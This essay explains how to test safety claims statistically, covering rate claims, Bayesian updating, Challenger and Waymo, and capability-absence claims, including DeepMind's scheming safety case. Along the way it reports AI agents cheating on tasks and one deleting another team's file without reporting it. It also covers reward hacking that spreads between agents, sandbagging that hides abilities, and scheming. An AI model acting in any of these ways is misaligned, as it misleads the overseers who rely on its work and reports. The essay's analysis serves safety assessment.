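Measuring the rate of rarer harms takes enormous exposure, but some behaviors that developers want to limit in AI systems are common enough to measure in a short test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

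Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Suppose a company claims that its accounting agent cheats in at most 1% of runs, and it watches 20 runs to check. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so one cheat is not enough to reject the claim. The chance of seeing two or more is about 1.7%, so two cheats are enough. But an agent that cheated as often as Gemini 4 Neon would have a 52% chance of passing this test by cheating at most once. To support the 1% claim, the company would need to watch about 300 runs and see no cheating.

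Gray Swan's figures also don't show that Astra meets a 1% limit and Sol breaks it. In 1,000 independent runs, a rate of 1.1% means 11 cheats, while a true rate of 1% would produce 10 on average. It takes 16 cheats to reject the claim that the true rate is at most 1%.

### What breaks the calculation

All these numbers are right only if someone notices every harm. The developer learned of the hospital break-in because the police found the chat session, and other victims may never find out that an AI was involved. Suppose the developer hears of one severe harm in four. After 100 million sessions at three times the claimed rate, there would be about 30 harms but only seven or eight reports, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 16 would be about 0.5%. If the developer knows the fraction, it can lower the threshold to six reports and will then catch the tripled rate about three times in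 four, so it's worth working hard to estimate the fraction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the institute did this for an automated monitor that looks for cheating: staff found examples by hand and checked how many the monitor missed. The institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds. If the reported harms are genuine and already enough to reject a claim, the claim still fails however many harms go unreported.

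To test a rate claim, a count also needs the right denominator. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user-reported incidents, 121 of them severe. If all 121 had come from one assistant, they would be far more than claim (b) allows in 100 million sessions, but about what it allows in 1.2 billion. The site has no figure for the total number of sessions, so its list can show what kinds of things go wrong but can't be used to test a rate.

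The same events can give different rates, depending on the denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity exercises. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5% and the average rate of honest solutions was 26.1%, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Crash rates also depend on what is counted. Waymo notes that in 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compares its own rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure will look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

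The assumption of independence can fail more badly than either of these. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, some in networks of 256 where agents could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

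Something similar could happen to the assistant if one user posts a working jailbreak and others copy it. Suppose severe harms always come in groups of five. If the true rate of harm is exactly 1 in 10 million, the expected number of groups in 10 million sessions is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 18%. A single group exceeds the threshold of four harms, so the developer would reject a true claim 18% of the time instead of 2%. Clean records also become less informative. At the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no harm in 30 million sessions would be 55% instead of 5%, and the rule of three would require five times as many sessions. A developer who suspects copying can count groups instead of harms, but then the claim must also be stated as a limit on groups.

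Chambers argues that every update, whether to a line of code or a parameter, invalidates any safety claim based on operating hours. Taken literally, this would mean that no field record could be used to test anything, because developers change their systems all the time. Strigini concedes that systems normally do change, but thinks the calculation still exposes overconfidence, since a claim that the data could not support even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong. Even so, small changes can matter. When Kouremetis added stern warnings to the instructions, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

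Suppose the assistant causes no severe harms in its first 90 million sessions, then the developer updates it and the next 10 million sessions bring four. The pooled count is 4 harms against an expected 10, so (b) appears to hold. The count for the new version alone is 4 against an expected 1, which rejects (b) for that version. Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, and says that recent versions dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. That is reasonable if the question is how Waymo has affected road safety so far. Someone who wants to know about last week's update needs a separate count, and needs to choose it before looking at the data, because the choice of where to split the data could itself produce the result.

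Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, go further and tie a count of events to one version of the software in one set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving through city junctions at a certain speed. They also found that when records are coarse, an assessor who tries to allow for the uncertainty can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For example, the log for an emergency braking monitor might record four failures but not whether the monitor braked for nothing or missed a real hazard.

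### Harm concentrated on a few

A rate claim can be true and well supported even when the harm is distributed in an intolerable way. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States becomes driverless tomorrow and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. The roads are four times as safe on average, but Koopman doubts that anyone would accept this and thinks they would be right not to. He keeps the comparison with human drivers as a minimum requirement but adds others, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users.

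A developer can respond by making a separate rate claim for each group. Waymo publishes some figures of this kind. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, so there is no sign that it has made passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians.

A claim about a single city has less data behind it. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 10, which is strong evidence that Waymo does better there. Waymo's cars have had none in Atlanta either, but over the 8.6 million miles they have driven there, human drivers would have had only about 1.9, with a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record by itself therefore can't show that Waymo does better in that city.

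The problem is worse for the assistant. Say 1% of its sessions are in Tamil, and severe harm occurs in them at 20 times the claimed limit, while in all other sessions it occurs at half the limit. The overall rate is then about 0.7 in 10 million, and (b) is true. After 100 million sessions the developer would expect about seven severe harms, two of them in Tamil sessions. If the Tamil rate were at the limit, the expected number in Tamil sessions would be 0.1, so two harms would be enough to reject a separate claim for Tamil. The developer would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least two. If the Tamil rate were only three times the limit, the chance would be under 4%. To support the Tamil claim by observing no severe harms, the developer would need 30 million Tamil sessions, which would take 3 billion sessions overall.

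Adding groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent claims, all true and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of rejecting at least one can reach 64%. Separate rates answer only part of Koopman's objection. He also lists cars that block fire engines or drive past stopped school buses. These are failures even when nobody gets hurt, but a limit on injuries would not count them.

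A developer will not think of every group beforehand. If two of the seven harms involve Tamil speakers and nobody had singled out Tamil, that is weak evidence, because some language was likely to stand out by chance. The developer can then make a claim about Tamil and test it on later sessions. If the claim implies an expected count of 0.05 severe harms in the next 500,000 Tamil sessions, one more in those sessions would be enough to reject it.

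## Rate claims: what one event does to confidence

If the assistant causes its first severe harm after a million sessions, the Poisson test doesn't reject claim (b), because rejection at that point requires two harms. Still, (b) seems less credible than it was before the harm. How much less depends on what else might be true and how likely that seemed beforehand, and the test doesn't include either factor.

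In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

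Suppose that one of these two figures is correct and that every flight carries the same risk p. The chance that the first loss comes on flight 25 is then

(1 − p)^24 × p

This probability is about 0.79% using the engineers' figure and 0.001% using the managers', so the record is about 790 times as likely if the engineers are right. Under Bayes' theorem, a person multiplies their prior odds in favour of the engineers' figure by this factor. Someone who had favoured the managers' figure at 100 to 1 should now favour the engineers' at about 8 to 1.

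Nearly all of that change comes from the last flight. The 24 safe flights would have raised the odds in favor of the managers' claim only from 100:1 to 127:1, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight has a 79% chance of surviving 24 flights. The loss then divided the odds by 1,000.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper's account of a later NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. On those figures, the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.71%, almost the same as on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. So the flight record discredited 1 in 100,000 but could hardly distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10. Bayes' theorem also compares only the hypotheses someone includes, and the argument in 1986 was between 1 in 100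 and 1 in 100,000.

### Updating a range of rates

An assessor will usually want to consider every possible rate instead of just two. A convenient way to do this is to describe her beliefs before seeing the data, her prior, by a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape α and an exposure β, and it treats what she already knows as roughly equivalent to having seen α events in β sessions. If she then observes k events in T sessions, she adds them on:

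Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T), with mean rate (α + k)/(β + T)

Swiss regulations require nuclear plants to update their components' failure rates in a similar way. Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes how the Leibstadt plant uses the formula to combine industry-wide data with its own records.

Setting aside the trial before release for now, suppose two assessors of the assistant both expect 1.0 severe harms per 10 million sessions, the first based on little evidence and the second on a good deal. A severe harm then occurs within the first 500,000 sessions.

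| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and exposure | 1; 10 million sessions | 10; 100 million sessions |
| Mean rate before, per 10 million | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean rate after | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Confidence in (b) before | 63% | 54% |
| Confidence in (b) after | 28% | 42% |

The Poisson test, which uses only the new sessions, narrowly rejects (b) on this record. The second assessor still gives (b) a 42% chance of being true. If the harm had come after a million sessions, the test would not have rejected (b), but the first assessor's confidence would still have fallen from 63% to 30%.

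The timing of the event matters as much as the prior. If the first assessor sees 60 million sessions with no harm and then learns of one, her mean estimate of the rate doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29 per 10 million, but her confidence in (b) falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

A strong prior can also hide a problem. If the second assessor's 100 million sessions' worth of knowledge comes from a different sort of assistant, averaging it with the new data will weaken a warning. Kasperek mentions a check in which the analyst calculates how probable the new data were under the prior, and a common cutoff for a serious conflict is 5%. The probability of at least one harm in the first 500,000 sessions was 4.8% under the weak prior and 4.9% under the strong one. Both assessors should therefore ask whether their prior suits this system before they rely on the updated figure.

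### The worst prior that fits

Few assessors could defend a whole gamma curve. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that a rate is below some target but no idea how to spread the other 10% over higher rates. When there has been at most one event, how she fills in the rest of the curve can decide the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the claim the least support. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

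Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. (Strigini was one of them.) The claim was that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that before any road testing the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than that. If the car then drives without a death, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% at barely worse than a human driver, since a car that only just misses the standard is the hardest to catch out by driving it. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the claim are

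9 × e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human rate and ε is one hundredth of it. For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. The classical method, which makes no use of prior beliefs, needs 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that the car meets the target needs 476 million.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a company that had reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles and then had one death would need about 1.5 billion more miles without a second to regain that confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. The assessor starts out 90% sure that the car's rate is between this floor and the target, but doesn't say where. After a death, the worst prior consistent with that statement has the whole 90% at the floor. A car that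 good would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the car misses the target. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, one death adds only about 160 million miles to the original 275 million.

Much of that penalty comes from the floor. If the assessor could justify a floor at a tenth of the target, the company would need about 630 million extra miles instead of 1.5 billion. Ruling out implausibly good cars therefore makes the claim easier to restore after a death. The 1.5 billion is best read as the mileage needed to satisfy the most sceptical person whose views are consistent with the stated beliefs. A company that finds it excessive can try to justify a narrower set of beliefs.

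### New versions, clusters and coarse records

After a serious accident, a developer will probably change the system, which makes it unclear how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no more testing. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed from scratch. It can need more because she was directly confident that the first version met its target, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

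In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) keep the software fixed and change the season. In their example, 14% of driving situations are difficult in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter data eventually stops helping, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter results apply to summer.

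Salako and Zhao found that a long run of successes can lower an assessor's confidence if she doubts that the test results are independent. A system whose failures come in bursts also has long quiet stretches, and a very long clean run may be one of them. In some cases a record with a few failures gave more confidence than a clean one, presumably because scattered failures are a sign that the system's failures don't come in bursts. Salako and Zhao also found that each further failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

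A single very pessimistic prior cannot settle all such doubts, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The worst prior for the claim that a failure rate is below some limit differs from the worst prior for the claim that the next thousand uses will go well. An assessor who uses the first prior to judge the second claim may be too optimistic without knowing it.

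Coarse records can lead to the same error, as Salako and Muhammad show in their 2026 paper on braking monitors and similar software. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor practically never misses a hazard, and then the monitor misses one. Her worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it, for the same reason as after the death on the road. But if the log doesn't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, she will calculate that a finite number of successes can restore her confidence.

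All of these results depend on what the assessor believed at the start. Strigini wrote in his reply to Jones on the safety engineers' mailing list that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence someone can have before it. That earlier confidence usually comes from an analysis of how the system might fail, and a field event can show that the analysis was wrong.

### A cause nobody listed

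Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the O-rings. No shuttle had been lost, so the flight record was still within any limit on losses.

In an experiment, an O-ring failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the erosion they had seen, and NASA officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built for. The bridge is still standing, but its designers did not expect any crack, so they don't know what will happen under the next load. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value.

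Erosion was evidence about the model behind the risk figure. When engineers cannot measure a rate, they often derive it from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system can cause harm, estimates a rate for each and adds them up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

The sum of the listed causes' rates is the total rate only if the list includes every cause that matters. That assumption is a universal claim, so a single event with an unlisted cause refutes it. The same event undercuts the rate claim, because the sum is no longer a reason to believe it.

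Suppose the assistant's developer had skipped the trial and derived (b) from a list of hazards whose rates add up to 0.3 severe harms per 10 million sessions. After 10 million sessions, a fault sends one user's answer to another, who takes a dose of medicine meant for someone else and is severely harmed. This harm leaves (b) unsupported, although the limit allows one on average and it would take four to reject (b). Mixed-up answers were not on the list, so the only evidence about how often they cause severe harm is this one case in 10 million sessions. Adding that rate to the 0.3 gives 1.3 per 10 million, which is over the limit, and the 95% upper bound for the new cause alone is 4.7.

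The mix-up would damage the argument nearly as much if the second user had noticed the mistake and taken nothing. The list would be just as incomplete, though the developer would know less about how often such faults do harm. Anthropic likewise raised its risk rating because of the gap in its filters, although it had found no resulting harm.

A developer can avoid such surprises on paper by changing what counts as a failure. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades kept cracking. The US aviation regulator treats a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely, and Feynman noted that by this definition no engine had yet failed. NASA reasoned that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but asked how well anyone knew it.

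### Can one surprise overturn any rate claim?

Every accident is new in some detail. If an unforeseen cause were enough to remove the support for a rate claim, a critic could reject any rate claim after its first accident by finding a detail that nobody had predicted, even though rate claims are meant to allow a certain number of harms.

This objection applies to rate claims that rest on lists of causes, but not to measured rates. A trial that counts severe harms includes those from every cause, even causes nobody has thought of. If we restore the assistant's 40-million-session trial, the mix-up is the only severe harm in 50 million sessions. The 95% upper bound is about 1 in 10.5 million, which is just enough to support (b). The event and the count since release are the same as before, but the claim keeps its support because it doesn't depend on the list.

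However, the unforeseen cause must have had the same chance to operate during the trial. If answers get mixed up only when the servers are overloaded, and the trial never overloaded them, those 40 million sessions are weak evidence about this danger. Before Challenger's launch, engineers had warned that the weather was much colder than at any earlier launch, according to Harry Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Even a perfect record in warmer weather would have been a poor guide to how the seals would behave that morning.

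A derived rate is more vulnerable, but new details alone don't defeat it. The developer has missed a cause only if the harm came about in a way the analysis doesn't describe. If the list of causes includes "wrong medical advice" about any drug, it already covers a first case that involves an unusual drug.

The developer can also include an allowance for surprises in a derived rate. Feynman did this for the shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He then had to add the risk from known problems that engineers had not solved. When a rate includes such an allowance,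 the first surprise uses up some of it, and the claim may survive.

But the allowance limits how low the claimed rate can be. NASA's managers put the risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000, and Feynman's allowance for surprises alone is 200 times that. Deriving a figure as low as the managers' requires believing that the list of causes is almost perfectly complete, and one unlisted cause is strong evidence that it isn't. So a single surprise can rightly remove the support for a very low derived rate. This affects the most ambitious claims in AI safety cases, such as a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on events that kill 1,000 people, because nobody can measure rates that low and they have to be derived.

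NASA's figure for the boosters had even less support. Jones reports that such rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. An early study for NASA disregarded this record and assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, and a later internal analysis assigned 1 in 100,000 to the kind of failure that destroyed Challenger. The US Air Force found no quantitative justification for the early study's choice, so the figure had little support for the O-ring failure to undercut.

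NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle missions, about 1 in 68. That record would support a claim that the programme averaged at most 1 loss in 20 flights, without any list of causes. It would not show how safe any particular flight was. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flights and a modern risk analysis to reconstruct how the risk had changed. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the losses of Challenger and later Columbia made those causes obvious.

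## Capability-absence claims: what "cannot" means and what refutes it

The assistant's third claim, (c), is that no attempt within the stated resources gets the model to find and exploit a software flaw unaided. Every attempt combines a prompt, a set of tools, a budget of time and computing power, and a user who sets it going, so (c) in full is:

¬∃ (prompt, tools, budget, user): the attempt succeeds

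A thousand prompts, 20 sets of tools, 5 budgets and 50 kinds of user make 5 million combinations, and users can write far more than a thousand prompts. The security experts could try only a tiny share of these combinations before release. If any untried combination works, it is a witness, meaning an example that makes "some attempt succeeds" true, and by Popper's asymmetry a single witness refutes (c).

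A claim in plain English can leave a further quantifier unstated. Suppose a developer writes that its model cannot break into hospitals. If this means that the model cannot break into any hospital, one break-in refutes it. If it means only that there are some hospitals the model cannot break into, the claim could still be true after the model had broken into a hundred others. Readers will assume the first meaning, so the developer should write "cannot break into any hospital" if the tests support it.

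### Lucky hits

A single lucky success may seem too little to refute "cannot". The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and can't do it again. Kenny held that this player lacks the ability to hit the bull. J. L. Austin had made a similar point about failure in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), using the example of a golfer who misses a short putt he could have holed. If both are right, a single attempt can't settle whether someone has an ability.

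Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin applied this literature to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model that refuses to write an exploit hasn't tried, so by this definition its refusals aren't evidence that it can't write one. A model that breaks into one server by luck and then fails every time it tries again doesn't have the capability.

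The definition fits ordinary speech and suits someone choosing a model for a job, but it suits a safety case less well, because the hospital's patients are no better off if the break-in was a fluke. In another of Kenny's examples, someone with a pack of cards can draw a card that is either red or black, but can't draw a red one at will, or a black one. Likewise, a model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into any particular hospital, which is little use to someone with a grudge against one of them. But a criminal who uses it against 1,000 hospitals, and doesn't mind which of them pays a ransom, has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

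### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Machine-learning researchers use the term pass@k for the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of success on each attempt. Testers who make 100 attempts will see a success only about 10% of the time, so they will usually report that the model never succeeded. If users then make a million attempts, about 1,000 will succeed.

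Defining "cannot" as p = 0 is too strict. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that a language model picks each piece of text at random from a distribution that gives every valid option some chance. In theory, it will eventually produce any text, including a working exploit. If (c) covers all possible attempts, it was therefore false before anyone tested it, just as the SHA-1 claim is false over all possible files. A developer can limit (c) to attempts that people actually make, or set an upper limit on p.

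Kim and colleagues count a question as beyond a model if p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, is below a small threshold ε, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if all 256 were wrong, they could be 95% confident that p was below about 0.012. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but adds a higher threshold for real capability. The model must solve a problem in at least 1 attempt in 8, a requirement meant to exclude lucky guesses. Problems between the two thresholds count as neither within the model's ability nor beyond it.

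So "cannot" has at least three readings, and a developer has to say which one it means:

| What the claim denies | Condition | An event that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | No attempt that people make within the stated resources succeeds | One verified success |
| Repeatable success | p < 0.001 in every set-up | Two successes in 100 attempts with one set-up |
| Reliable success | p < 1/8 in every set-up | Six successes in 20 attempts with one set-up |

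The counts in the lower two rows come from the same 5% test used for rate claims. One success in 100 attempts is not enough to reject p < 0.001, because the chance of at least one success would be about 10% if p were exactly 0.001. A user's report of a break-in that doesn't give the number of attempts refutes the claim that no attempt succeeds, but it doesn't settle the other two claims.

The words "in every set-up" matter because a clever prompt or a better toolkit changes p. A claim that denies repeatable success is a universal claim with a rate claim inside it: for every set-up in scope, the success rate is below the limit. Pooling everyone's attempts can hide a counterexample. Suppose users make a million attempts and only nine succeed, all from one user who made ten attempts with an unusually good toolkit. The pooled rate is 9 in a million, far below 0.001, but the rate with that toolkit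 is about 90%, so the claim is false.

Small improvements can also have large effects when a task has many steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the whole chain in 0.24% of attempts. At 70% per step, it completes the chain in 17% of attempts. By Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the model has gone from incapable to capable without learning any new kind of step. They tested this by training models on single-step algebra puzzles and then giving them puzzles with two to five steps. Success on the longer puzzles closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

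A user can produce much the same improvement without any training. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, someone who can only check the final result will need about 400 full runs on average, while someone who can check each step and repeat only the failures will need about 17 single-step tries. Hackers can often check each step, because they see whether a password worked before they move on.

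The right reading of "cannot" therefore depends on how much time and resources each attempt takes. A hacker may learn within seconds whether an exploit worked and can try thousands more, so a useful claim has to rule out even rare success. A person trying to grow a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt, so a claim that rules out only reliable success is more useful there.

The stricter readings are very hard to support by counting failures. If the experts tested the assistant on 30 programs without a break-in, the rule of three still allows p to be as high as 10%. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts to have at most a 5% chance of success, p has to be below about 5 in a million. Testers would need nearly 600,000 attempts without a success to show this, 58 times as many as the attacker. Developers instead give the model tasks that ought to be easier than a real attack, or more help than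 an attacker would have, and argue that a model that fails under those conditions would also fail under harder ones.

### From failed tests to a missing skill

Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber risk sets out this argument in full. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show a system is safe.

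The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the claim, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is that the model would not help attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". This is a universal claim, and after an incident people are likely to argue about what counts as "realistic".

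The developer then draws up risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. "Cannot uplift" here means that the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. The claim is therefore about uplift, or how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Goemans and colleagues require the developer to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with difficult ones.

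Evaluators can't test a model by letting it attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set of exercises tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them, each with a threshold score. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only web search. These baselines are uncertain because human volunteers may try less hard than real criminals.

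Evaluators also have to choose the settings for the tasks. The model can work alone, work with occasional hints, or answer questions from a person doing the exercise. Tests with human participants show whether the model makes novices more skilled. It also matters how the model performs without them, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an automated agent from the model and that agent could be more capable than the attacker.

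Suppose the model fails the exercises. The conclusion that it lacks the skill then depends on two further assumptions:

(has the skill ∧ tasks representative ∧ skill fully elicited) → passes the tasks

By Duhem's argument, the failed tests show only that at least one of the three assumptions on the left is false. The developer wants to conclude that the false one is the skill, so it has to defend the other two. Goemans and colleagues list several reasons to doubt them. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on. Scores on separate exercises can miss what a model achieves by combining skills. A hostile state may also own a private collection of software flaws and train the model on it, which the evaluators can't do.

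Elicitation can fail because the evaluators don't try hard enough or because the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to address weak effort by improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, at least when the attackers are sophisticated. They also suggest setting thresholds low enough that a later improvement in performance would not necessarily be dangerous. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, helps with both problems but isn't guaranteed to solve either. The template assumes, without support, that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important ways elicitation can fail. This is another claim that a list is complete, so it would be refuted by an important way of failing that isn't on the list.

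The institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the thresholds. A model that solves none of the exercises is probably harmless even if the exercises are mediocre, but one that scores just below a threshold could be dangerous if the threshold is set slightly too high.

The template has no tests for novel attacks, because nobody can write an exercise for an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer promises to monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing more widely, to revise the safety case if something new appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm may come too fast for these measures, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't effectively withdraw it.

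The evidence also doesn't fit the form of the claim. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the claim is that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Good monitoring is no evidence for that, since it shows only that the developer would find out if the claim were false. The first novel attack would refute the claim even if the monitoring worked perfectly. The evidence could support a weaker claim, that the developer would detect and stop novel attacks before they did unacceptable harm.

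### DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this type for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth on a par with the best humans, and situational awareness, roughly the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of them:

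severe harm → (stealth ∧ awareness)
¬stealth ∨ ¬awareness
therefore no severe harm

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

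One assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth and situational awareness considered how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked each ability than if it had it. The assessment found moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The results for situational awareness were much the same.

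The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the safety case. In one, on DeepMind's use of evaluations, they argued that DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, that the tests of awareness were narrow, and that the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear what system DeepMind had tested, since a model in use may have tools and accumulated context that a model in a test does not. Their most general objection was that tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is about the absence of an ability. They concluded from experience in other industries that behavioural tests of a system nobody can see inside are not enough by themselves when the stakes are this high.

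Despite this objection, the reviewers gave such tests some weight, and other evidence, such as the design of the oversight system, could add support. But the objection does mean that a demonstration in the field would have less evidence to overcome. If a claim has only weak support, even an incomplete report that a model has done what the claim rules out will soon defeat it.

In one respect, DeepMind's argument resists demonstrations better than claim (c): if the model demonstrates great stealth, the developer can still rely on its lack of awareness. Someone who is 90% confident in each branch and has independent doubts about them should think there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. However, a model that sandbags could be hiding both abilities. If half of the doubt about each branch is a suspicion of such sandbagging, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%.

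The reviewers also attacked the first premise more directly. DeepMind had supported the need for stealth by claiming that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. This is also a capability-absence claim, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

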